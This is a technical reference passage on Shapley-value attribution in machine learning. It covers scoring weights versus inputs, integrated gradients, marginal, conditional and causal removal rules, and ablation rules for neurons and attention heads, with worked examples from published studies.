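In a neural network, inputs and weights also meet as products, but nonlinear steps follow. Neuron $j$ in the first layer computes the sum

$$h_j = \sum_i w_{ij}x_i + b_j,$$

where $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and the rest of the network receives the inputs only through these sums. Setting $x_i$ to zero deletes the term $w_{ij}x_i$ from every sum. Setting all the outgoing weights of $x_i$ to zero deletes exactly the same terms. Every $h_j$ is then the same in both cases, so the output is the same too, whatever the later layers do with it.

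The argument also works for several inputs at once, so it covers every coalition. It follows that if all the outgoing weights of an input together count as one player, the input game and the weight game are identical when absent players become zero. (This proof comes directly from the definitions and not from a published paper, and the same goes for the other results on networks below where no author is named.)

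The proof requires each weight to belong to a single input, but networks that process images often reuse one weight at many positions. In the simplest case, $y = w(x_1 + x_2)$, setting $w$ to zero removes both inputs, and no weight corresponds to $x_1$ alone.

If the absent input takes a fixed value $c_i$ instead of zero, the term $w_{ij}x_i$ becomes $w_{ij}c_i$, which is the same for every case. Removing the input is then the same as deleting its outgoing weights and adding $w_{ij}c_i$ to each bias $b_j$. For the linear model with baseline $(2, 5)$, deleting both weights and adding $4 - 5$ to the bias gives $-1$, the output for the typical customer. If the replacement values are random draws from the data, the change in the biases is also random.

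An analyst could build this shift into the model by measuring every input from its baseline. The linear model then has inputs $(1, -1)$ and a bias of $-1$. If absent weights become zero, the weights receive the same scores as the inputs, $(2, 1)$. The earlier sign conflict therefore arose because the analyst and the developer compared the customer's output with different reference outputs, not simply because one scored inputs and the other scored weights.

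A calculation in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (Li and Cui, 2019) can illustrate the equivalence in a nonlinear model. It uses a neuron with weights $(1, 2, 3)$, bias $-1$, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the inputs $(-1, 2, -1)$, the sum is $-1 + 4 - 3 - 1 = -1$, so the neuron outputs 0. The second input alone gives an output of 3, and the first two together give 2. All other coalitions give 0.

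Averaging over the six orders gives scores of $-1/6$, $4/3$ and $-7/6$. Each input has one weight here, so these are also the scores of the three weights when absent weights are set to zero. Li and Cui emphasise that the scores are not zero although the neuron is switched off. The second input pushes the neuron towards switching on, and the other two push it towards staying off.

### One input with several weights

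Most inputs to a network have many outgoing weights, and an analyst who wants a score for every weight must treat them as separate players. This changes the game again. Take the network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2),$$

where $x_1 = 1$ feeds $h_1$ and $h_2$, $x_2 = 1$ feeds $h_3$, and all weights are 1. With everything present the output is $3 - 2 = 1$.

If the inputs are the players and absent inputs are set to 0, $x_1$ alone gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 2) = 0$ and $x_2$ alone gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2) = 0$. A nonzero output requires both inputs, so each gets 1/2.

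If the players are instead the three weights that connect the inputs to $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, any two of them give 0 and all three give 1, so each weight gets 1/3. The two weights of $x_1$ get 2/3 in total, although $x_1$ got 1/2 as an input. Both games set absent players to zero and have the same total, so the difference comes entirely from splitting one player in two.

A linear model doesn't show this effect because its output is a sum with one term per weight. By additivity, each weight's Shapley value is its own term, however the weights are grouped. In the network above, the ReLU makes one weight's contribution depend on whether the others are present.

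Which version is better depends on what someone could remove. A loan applicant cannot supply half of an income figure, so $x_1$ is either present or absent. But a developer who wants to shrink the network can delete one of the weights on $x_1$ and keep the other, so separate scores make more sense for that purpose.

The Owen value can give scores for individual weights that still agree with the scores for inputs. If the two weights of $x_1$ form one group and the weight of $x_2$ forms another, each group gets 1/2 and each weight of $x_1$ gets 1/4. The scores agree in every network that meets the condition of the proof above, because each group's total is its Shapley value as a single player, which equals the Shapley value of the input when baselines are zero.

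### Integrated gradients

A method called integrated gradients avoids the effect of splitting in another way. It does not switch players on one at a time. It moves all of them from their baselines to their actual values together, at the same relative pace, and adds up each player's influence along the way. For an input $x_i$ with baseline $b_i$, the score is

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha,$$

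where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far and the derivative measures how strongly the output responds to $x_i$ at that point. The scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, as Shapley values do.

When both inputs of the network above start at zero, the ReLU receives $3\alpha - 2$ at fraction $\alpha$ of the path, so the output stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches 2/3. Over the last third of the path, the output's derivative is 2 with respect to $x_1$, because $x_1$ feeds two neurons, and 1 with respect to $x_2$. The scores are therefore 2/3 and 1/3. If the three weights start at zero instead and the inputs stay fixed, the ReLU again receives $3\alpha - 2$, and the derivative with respect to each weight is 1 over the last third. Each weight scores 1/3, so the two weights on $x_1$ total 2/3, the same as $x_1$ itself.

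With zero baselines, the agreement holds generally, as long as the biases stay fixed and each weight multiplies only one input. Scaling all the inputs by $\alpha$ has the same effect on every $h_j$ as scaling all the first-layer weights by $\alpha$. Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the output with respect to $h_j$. The score of input $x_i$ is then $x_i\sum_j w_{ij}\int g_j\,d\alpha$, and the score of weight $w_{ij}$ is $w_{ij}x_i\int g_j\,d\alpha$. Summing the weight scores over $j$ gives the input's score.

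So integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the inputs of this network different scores. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) work out when this happens. The two methods agree on models that are sums of separate functions of each input, and on products of distinct inputs. The joint game for a linear model is a sum of such products, so both methods would give the same four scores.

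The Shapley value and integrated gradients disagree on $x_1x_2^2$. For a change from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the formulas of Feng and colleagues give 1/2 to each input under Shapley, but 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$ under integrated gradients. The reason is similar to the one for splitting. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to each of the three factors, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_2$, while the Shapley value counts the two copies of $x_2$ as one player.

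The methods can differ more sharply when the output depends on which input is larger. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(3, 2)$ with zero baselines, integrated gradients attributes all 3 units to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the larger input along the whole path. The Shapley values are 2 and 1, because $x_2$ would have produced 2 by itself. Feng and colleagues note that such interactions arise naturally in ReLU networks, but in their simulations with these networks they did not find the differences excessively large. They recommend the Shapley version because integrated gradients does not work for models built from decision trees.

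Integrated gradients still depends on the choice of baselines. In the linear model it gives the same attributions as Shapley values, $(2, 1)$ for the inputs and $(3, -4)$ for the weights. It also requires every point on the path from the baseline to the actual value to be meaningful, and Mei and Lin observe that a point halfway between two versions of a bank's code may not be.

### One function with different weights

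With a fixed baseline, the inputs' scores depend only on which output the model gives for each input. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same input scores, however different they are inside. The scores of their weights can still differ.

The function $f = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ doubles positive inputs and turns negative ones into 0 both when $(w, v) = (2, 1)$ and when $(w, v) = (1, 2)$, so no test of the model's behaviour could tell the two versions apart. With baseline weights $(1, 1)$ and input $x = 1$, the output is 2 and the baseline output is 1, which leaves 1 unit of credit to divide. The whole unit goes to the only weight that differs from its baseline, which is $w$ in the first version and $v$ in the second.

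This is not necessarily a defect, because if $(1, 1)$ were the weights before training, the scores would correctly show which weight training changed. But they would describe how this particular network came to compute its function, and could mislead someone who wanted to understand the function itself.

With zero baselines, both versions give $w$ and $v$ a score of 1 each. This holds more generally when someone multiplies the incoming weights and the bias of a ReLU neuron by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. Each pruned network then still computes the same function as its counterpart, so no coalition changes its value. But zero baselines do not protect against the shift described earlier, in which measuring an input from a different starting point moved credit between its weight and the constant. (Zero also raises problems of its own as the meaning of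 an absent weight.)

### "SHAP values for weights" in a binary network

A method may report "SHAP values for weights" without treating the weights as the players. *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks* (Leblanc and Germain, 2022) offers scores for inputs, neurons and weights in networks whose hidden neurons have only two possible outputs. Each hidden neuron's output indicates whether a weighted sum of its inputs has reached a threshold. The paper's training method adds neurons one at a time and, in the experiments, limits each neuron to two inputs.

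With a single hidden layer, the output of the network is a constant plus a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. By additivity, the SHAP value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i(f) = \sum_k v_k\,\phi_i(h_k),$$

where $h_k$ is the output of neuron $k$, $v_k$ is its weight in the final sum, and $\phi_i(h_k)$ is the SHAP value of input $i$ when neuron $k$ alone is the model. Leblanc and Germain use the size of each term, averaged over the data, as the importance of the connection from input $i$ to neuron $k$. This is also efficient. The number of coalitions grows exponentially only with the inputs of a single neuron, so a neuron with two inputs has four, however many inputs the network has.

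The connection scores therefore come from games among inputs. When input $i$ is absent from a coalition, a value from the data replaces it, and its weight stays in place. If an input had the same value in every row of the data, all its connections would score zero no matter how large their weights were. A game among weights would set absent weights to some baseline, and could give that input's weights a lot of credit.

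Their housing example shows the difference. The task is to predict house prices in California, in units of \$100,000, from eight features of a block of houses. The trained network has five neurons and uses three of the features: the median income in thousands of dollars, the median age of the houses, and the total number of bedrooms. Its prediction starts at 1.00 and adds

- 1.27 if income exceeds 65.46,
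- 1.01 if income plus 0.59 times age exceeds 63.56,
- 0.60 if income exceeds 28.20,
- 0.36 if there are more than 622 bedrooms,
- 0.27 if age exceeds 20.

The network is about as accurate as a decision tree of depth three (a mean squared error of 0.636 on test data, against 0.641 for the tree), and the list is easy to read. Leblanc and Germain report that income is the most important feature, and that it matters more than the other input in the one neuron with two inputs. They call that other input the number of bedrooms in their text, but their equation has age.

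For a block with a median income of 50 and a median age of 30, the two-input neuron computes $50 + 0.59 \times 30 = 67.7$. This exceeds the threshold of 63.56, so the neuron adds 1.01 to the prediction. In a game between the neuron's two weights, where an absent weight is set to zero, neither weight alone brings the sum above the threshold, so each gets about 0.5.

We can now apply the rule that Leblanc and Germain use. For simplicity, the data contain only one other block, with an income of 30 and an age of 40. That block gives 53.6, which is below the threshold. Replacing its income with 50 gives 73.6, and the neuron switches on. Replacing its age with 30 instead gives 47.7, and the neuron stays off. Income gets the full 1.01 and age gets nothing.

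Only the replacement rule causes this difference. Each input has exactly one weight within a neuron, and the neurons' contributions add up. If Leblanc and Germain replaced absent inputs with zero, their scores for a single case would equal those of a true game among the first-layer weights.

The algorithm, as printed, also ignores the signs of the contributions when it adds them up. This can inflate the importance of an input whose connections have opposing effects. For example, a block with a median income of 40 is above the threshold of 28.20, which raises its predicted price relative to the average, and below the threshold of 65.46, which lowers it. These two effects partly cancel in an ordinary SHAP value, but the algorithm adds their sizes. Income would probably still rank first in this network, because it feeds the three neurons with the largest effects, but the order of the inputs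 could change in a network less dominated by one input.

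## What does it mean for an input to be absent?

In the housing example, age got about half of a neuron's credit under one removal rule and none under another. Each rule defines an input's absence differently, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

### Four removal rules

Let $x_S$ stand for the values of the present inputs in the case at hand, $\bar{S}$ for the set of absent inputs, and $X$ for a case drawn at random from the data. Most of the literature uses one of four rules:

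- A fixed baseline fills every gap from one reference case $b$, such as all zeros or the average customer: $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar{S}})$.
- Marginal removal fills the gaps from a random row of the data, whatever the present inputs are, and averages the outputs over the rows: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$.
- Conditional removal averages only over cases that share the present inputs' values: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
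- Causal removal averages over the cases that would arise if someone set the present inputs to their values: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed the causal rule in *Causal Shapley Values*. Its *do* notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, which distinguishes setting a value from observing it. For example, seeing a low barometer reading is a reason to expect rain, but pushing the needle down by hand is not.

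Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational". These names can mislead, because "interventional" here refers to changing what goes into the model, not to changing anything in the world. Heskes and colleagues therefore called their rule "causal".

By additivity, the scores from marginal removal are the average of the fixed-baseline scores computed with each row of the data as the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this the random baseline. They distinguish it from a variant that draws each absent input from a separate row, which also breaks the links among the absent inputs. Suppose a model returns $x_1x_2$ and the inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 over the real rows but 0.25 with separate draws, so the scores for the case $(1, 1)$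 sum to 0.5 under the random baseline and 0.75 under the variant.

### Two inputs that are always equal

An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how the four rules differ. Two inputs can each be 0 or 1. They are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. For the case $(1, 1)$, the rules give these games:

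| Removal rule | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Fixed baseline $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Causal, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or they share a cause | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Causal, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ or each affects the other | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

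With a baseline of ones, the case and the baseline are identical, so there is no difference in output to divide between the inputs. An input that matches its baseline always scores zero, however much the model depends on it. The marginal scores are the average of the two fixed-baseline rows, because the data contain $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ equally often.

Conditional removal gives half the credit to an input that the model never uses. Among cases where $x_2$ is 1, $x_1$ is also 1, so the average output is $v(\{2\}) = 1$. Whichever input joins first raises the average from 0.5 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each input's contribution averages 0.25 over the two orders. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because $x_2$ changes $v$ through what it reveals about $x_1$, even though it never changes $f$.

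The causal scores depend on how the two inputs came to be equal. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ to 1 does not change $x_1$, and the average output stays at 0.5. The same is true if a third factor causes both. But if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also makes $x_1$ equal to 1, and $x_2$ receives credit for this indirect effect.

### Marginal removal as an intervention on the model

Lundberg and Lee's original rule was conditional removal, which they approximated with marginal removal. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warned that treating dependent inputs as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and they extended Kernel SHAP to handle dependence. Janzing and colleagues (2019) argued instead that marginal removal was the right rule and should not be modified to account for dependence.

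Their argument separates a person's true features from the numbers someone enters into the program. Ordinarily the two are the same, but a user could type in a different income without changing anyone's pay. The program's output depends only on the numbers entered. To find the effect of one entry, we should therefore set it by hand and let the others follow their usual joint distribution, whatever value we typed. The average output is then given by exactly the marginal formula. This requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world.

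Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of people's movements. They took the correct contribution of an input to be its weight times its distance from the average, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Marginal removal came much closer to these values than conditional removal did, but under this definition it could only go wrong through sampling error. Aas and colleagues report that their method comes closer to the true Shapley values, by which they mean the conditional ones. Neither set of tests can settle the dispute, because each group measured accuracy against the definition it prefers.

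### Running the model on impossible inputs

The main objection to marginal removal is that it combines values that never occur together. In the equal-inputs example, it runs the model on $(1, 0)$. Christopher Frye and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, calling such inputs "impossible data points". A fixed baseline has the same problem.

Evaluating the model at $(1, 0)$ does no harm when the model returns $x_1$, but other models can behave the same on all real data and differently there. All four models in the next table return 0 for $(0, 0)$ and 1 for $(1, 1)$, which are the only cases that ever occur:

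| Model | Output at $(1, 0)$ | Output at $(0, 1)$ | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 11 | −10 | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The conditional scores are the same in every row, because conditional removal uses only the model's outputs on cases that can occur. They therefore cannot show which input the program reads. The marginal scores do show this, but in the last row they are 5.5 and −5 for an output only 0.5 above average, and these large numbers come entirely from inputs that no real case will have.

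*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives a more realistic example. A developer trains a model on $x_1$, $x_2$ and a third input that is always their product. When only the third is absent, marginal removal fills in a value that almost certainly isn't the product of the other two. The model saw no such inputs in training, so its output depends on how it extrapolates.

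Model builders can also exploit this to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on a protected attribute on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

### The difficulties of conditional removal

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the two rules as a catch-22, because conditional removal has serious problems of its own. An exact calculation with $d$ inputs requires $2^d$ distributions, one for every set of inputs that might be present. Analysts have to estimate these distributions, and the model being explained usually contains no information about them. An algorithm for tree models avoids most of this work by counting the training cases that reach each leaf. But it can't credit an input that the trees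 never use, so its scores can differ from true conditional ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also lists the difficulty of estimation as a disadvantage and describes the debate over when to use each rule as ongoing.

Even without estimation error, the scores depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose conditional removal for inputs $A$ and $B$ gives the two-player game from the start of this reference, with values 4, 2 and 10, so that they score 6 and 4. Now add an input $C$ that always equals $B$. Knowing $C$, or both $B$ and $C$, is worth the same as knowing $B$ alone. Kumar and colleagues' formulas give 6.67 to $A$ and 1.67 each to $B$ and $C$. The total for $B$ and its copy falls from 4 to 3.33, although the model makes the same prediction for every real case. If $B$ were a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity and $C$ a perfect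 stand-in for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures for ethnicity depending on whether they listed $C$.

Sundararajan and Najmi tested conditional removal on medical data from 442 people with diabetes. They trained a linear model on ten inputs to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They used the lasso, a training method that sets many weights to zero, and the resulting model used only three inputs: body mass index (weight 399), blood pressure (4.9) and one blood serum measurement (291). The other seven had no effect on its predictions. Conditional removal still gave them nonzero scores, whereas a fixed baseline gave all seven exactly zero.

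Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional averages directly from the rows that matched the patient on the present inputs. This works badly when inputs are continuous, because few patients share exactly the same measurements. In the extreme case, if none of the patient's values appears elsewhere in the data, any nonempty coalition matches only the patient's own row. Whichever input joins first is then credited with the whole difference from the average, and the rest get nothing. Each of the ten inputs is first in a tenth of the orders, so for a patient whose prediction is 50 points above average, every input would score 5, including those the model doesn't use. They found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to produce such equal scores. Counting approximate matches as well made the estimates less sensitive, but the scores changed with how close a match had to be.

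A better estimate of the distributions could fix the equal scores, but unused inputs that are correlated with used ones would still get credit, since that is how conditional removal is supposed to work.

### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right rule depends on the purpose of the explanation. Marginal removal suits explaining a particular model, while conditional removal suits learning about the process that produced the data. They support this with two experiments.

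The first concerns loan applicants who want to reduce their predicted risk of default. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional one.

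This result was almost guaranteed because logistic regression is linear in the log odds of default, so the marginal score of an input is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when that input is set to its average. The experiment still shows that the conditional ranking can lead applicants to change inputs that hardly affect the model's output. But real applicants can't always change one input while keeping the others fixed, so the marginal ranking isn't necessarily good advice either.

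Their other experiment aimed to find genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. Then they trained a lasso model. When several genes carry similar information, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be among the 40. Conditional removal spreads credit to the correlated genes, and ranking genes by these scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores.

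This is better evidence, because the correct answer didn't come from either removal rule. Still, Chen and colleagues also kept marginal removal by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a similar method that tends to share weight among correlated inputs. The model itself then spread the credit across the genes. So a researcher who wants to learn about the data can change the model instead of the removal rule.

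In a third example, Chen and colleagues used health records from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, deliberately leaving out body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index no credit, while conditional removal gave it some and reduced the other inputs' scores. They consider the conditional result useful for detecting bias, because a model can depend indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers have removed. Sundararajan and Najmi see a danger in it, because an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses the attribute directly. Both concerns are reasonable, and an auditor needs to know that a conditional score for an unused input is evidence that other inputs carry information about it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tools, such as checking correlations, can also find inputs that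 stand in for a removed attribute.

### Causes outside the model

Heskes and colleagues object that neither marginal nor conditional removal explains causes, and illustrate the problem with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The season affects the temperature, and both are inputs to a model that predicts the number of rentals. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted similar numbers, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal removal explains the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature, even though 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal removal explains them differently because it credits the season with its effect on the temperature as well as its direct effect on the prediction.

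Conditional removal would also credit the season for what it reveals about the temperature. But it would credit an effect for what it reveals about its cause in the same way. In a model of hotel bookings that used only the season, conditional removal would give some credit to the temperature, although heating the city wouldn't change the season.

Causal removal requires knowledge that the data alone can't provide. All the rows of the equal-inputs table come from the same data, but the causal scores are $(0.5, 0)$ under some assumptions and $(0.25, 0.25)$ under others. Real examples are often uncertain in this way. Obesity and sleep apnoea, for instance, may share a genetic cause, or each may make the other worse. The method of Heskes and colleagues requires a rough order of the inputs (in the bicycle example, the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather) rather than a complete causal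 diagram. It also requires a judgement on whether inputs at the same stage share a cause or affect each other.

Frye and colleagues had earlier proposed another way to use causal knowledge, asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ in the equal-inputs example, $x_2$ always joins first and gets the whole 0.5, while $x_1$, the only input that the model reads, gets 0. Asymmetric Shapley values give up the symmetry axiom and can be unstable. For a model that returns 1 when two independent binary inputs differ, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4 when the output is 1. Heskes and colleagues point out that if the analyst declares $x_1$ a cause of $x_2$, even if it has no actual effect on $x_2$, the asymmetric scores change to 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$.

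### Choosing the comparison group

Both marginal and conditional removal need background data, and the analyst can choose which cases to include. Pliatsika gives the example of a student who received a B+ and wants to know why. We could compare the student with the whole class or only with students who received an A−.

Suppose a model predicts grade points as 0.02 times the exam mark plus 0.02 times the homework mark. The student scored 85 on the exam and 80 on the homework, so the model predicts 3.3 points, a B+.

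| Comparison group | Average exam mark | Average homework mark | Average prediction | Exam score | Homework score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | 70 | 80 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A− students | 87 | 98 | 3.7 | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.4 |

A student did better than the class because of a good exam but missed an A− because of weak homework. A student who wanted to improve would find the comparison with an A− more useful.

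The totals differ by 0.7, which is also the difference between the groups' average predictions. Pliatsika shows that this always holds. By efficiency, the scores under background data $D$ add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_D[f(X)]$. Subtracting the total for $D_2$ from the total for $D_1$ cancels $f(x)$:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(D_1) - \sum_i \phi_i(D_2) = \mathbb{E}_{D_2}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[f(X)].$$

This result concerns only the totals, so a different group with the same average prediction can still change the individual scores. If another class averaged 80 on the exam and 70 on homework, its average prediction would also be 3.0, but the student's scores would be 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0.3 and 0.

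The comparison group also affects how much credit a common value receives. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model adds two independent inputs, each of which can be 1 or 2. Suppose the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. For the case $(2, 2)$, the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal scores make sense because they explain why this output differs from the average, and the rarer value contributes more to that difference. Their reply seems right when the comparison is with the average. Someone who wants equal scores can use a fixed baseline of $(1, 1)$, which gives each input a score of 1.

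Comparison cases can also restrict an explanation to what a person could change. For someone refused a loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then scores zero even if the lender's model uses it, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change, such as education.

### Recent treatments of the choice

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey 105 works and call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. They list the marginal, conditional and single-baseline versions without recommending one for every purpose. They say that two methods can disagree without either being wrong, and illustrate this with the model $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. A baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives each input 1/2, while a baseline of $(1, 0)$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because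 only $x_2$ differs from its baseline. If the two inputs are always equal in the data, $(1, 0)$ is an impossible case, which conditional removal would avoid.

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) study language models that process financial text and commit to one rule for absent inputs, a fixed baseline. They chose it for the axioms it satisfies, and Sundararajan and Najmi proved that it is the only method that satisfies a certain set of them. In one of their examples, FinBERT, a model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1, gives about 0.94 to a sentence in which a company reports strong earnings for the quarter.

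For the baseline, Chen and Guo wrote a neutral sentence, "The company reported financial statement for this year", which the model rates at −0.04. When absent, "strong" becomes an empty space, "earnings" becomes "financial statement", and "this quarter" becomes "this year". The opening words are the same in both sentences, so they score zero by design. "Strong" scores 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "this quarter" −0.02. These add up to 0.98, the difference between the model's ratings of the two sentences.

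The result is plausible, and a hand-written baseline is easier to understand than an average over thousands of unrelated sentences. The mixed sentences are slightly ungrammatical, but most still make sense, so impossible inputs are probably a mild problem here. However, the axioms that justify using a fixed baseline don't determine which sentence it should be. An analyst could replace "strong" with "weak" rather than with an empty space, and "strong" would then probably score well above 0.95, because its score would also include the difference between bad news and neutral news.

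## What does it mean for a neuron or a weight to be absent?

A patient can have no cough, and a sentence can omit the word "strong". But a neuron always outputs some number and a weight always has some value, so it is less obvious what a network should compute without them. Researchers who study the inside of networks call removing a part "ablation" and use several rules for it. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, note that the result of an ablation depends on what replaces the part, which components count as one unit and how the analyst measures the output. In this report's terms, these are the removal rule, the players and the explained output.

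### Replacing a neuron's output

Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for the case at hand. Its average output over the data is 9.5, and for a second, contrasting case it outputs 12. It feeds the model's output with a weight of 1, and everything else in the model is added separately. Its credit is then 10 minus whatever replaces it:

| Replacement | Value | Credit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | How much does the neuron's whole output add? |
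| Average output | 9.5 | 0.5 | How much does it matter that the neuron departs from its usual level here? |
| Output for the contrasting case | 12 | −2 | How much of the difference between the two cases passes through this neuron? |

These are also Shapley values, because the neuron adds the same amount to every coalition.

Zero and average replacement differ by the constant part of the output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this explicit for attention heads, which carry information from one word to another in a language model, by splitting a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation specific to the input. Zero replacement removes both, and average replacement removes only the deviation. In the example, a developer could delete the neuron, add 9.5 to the bias of the next layer, and lose only 0.5 for this case.

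Another rule, resampling, replaces the neuron's output with its output for another case chosen at random. The average credit here is again 0.5, but resampling and average replacement can give different results when a nonlinear step follows. If a neuron outputs either 0 or 19, each half the time, its average of 9.5 never occurs, and later layers may respond to it strangely. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says average replacement carries less risk of unusual activity than replacement with zero, but some risk remains.

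We can treat the neurons of a single layer as inputs to the rest of the network. Setting a neuron to zero, to its average or to its value in the contrasting case then corresponds to using a fixed baseline, and resampling its value corresponds to marginal removal. Conditional removal is harder to transfer because the values of internal components often determine one another, as Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. If the remaining components determine the absent one's value, conditional removal changes nothing.

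### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage a prediction: deletion, which removes information about the input that later layers need, and spoofing, which inserts false information. If a neuron that normally outputs between 9 and 12 outputs 0 instead, the model may respond as if it had received a different input, or one unlike anything in training.

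Optimal ablation isolates the effect of deletion by replacing the component with the constant that does the least damage on average over the data. A constant carries no information about the individual case, so any extra damage from using zero, the average or a resampled value instead must come from spoofing. In the neuron example, if damage means squared error in the output, the best constant is the average. In a real network, finding the best constant requires gradient descent.

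They compared the rules on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences with two names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacement with zero, 33% as much as replacement with the average, and 18% as much as resampling. So in this task, most of the damage from zero replacement came from inserting the zero rather than from losing the component.

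Li and Janson also ranked the components by the damage from each rule, and compared these rankings with one that took replacement values from the same sentence with different names:

| Rule | Rank correlation with the contrasting-sentence rule |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Average | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 |

The 0.590 shows that changing the rule can change which components look important and how important they look. It doesn't prove that the optimal constant is the best rule, because the contrasting-sentence rule is not a ground truth. Li and Janson note that a contrasting sentence can still give away useful information about the original.

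Optimal ablation is hard to use with Shapley values because the best constant for one neuron may change when other neurons are also absent. A strict version would need a new search for every coalition, as the tunability game for hyperparameters does. Reusing one set of constants takes less computation, but they would no longer be optimal in most coalitions.

Sometimes the choice of rule matters less. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) estimated how the components of an image classifier affect its predictions, once by setting their outputs to zero and once by halving them, and the two sets of scores were very similar. However, halving an output moves it in the same direction as zeroing it, so this is weak evidence about the effect of replacing it with an average.

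Replacing with zero can also be more practical. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that the feasible versions of average replacement often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore uses zero, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on those heads, not as a precise measure of what they do.

### Neurons that feed other neurons

When the players are in different layers, the removal rule must also define what a present neuron outputs if the neurons that feed it are absent. For example, if neuron A outputs 10 and neuron B passes that value on unchanged as the model's output, the rule must define what B outputs when B is present but A is absent.

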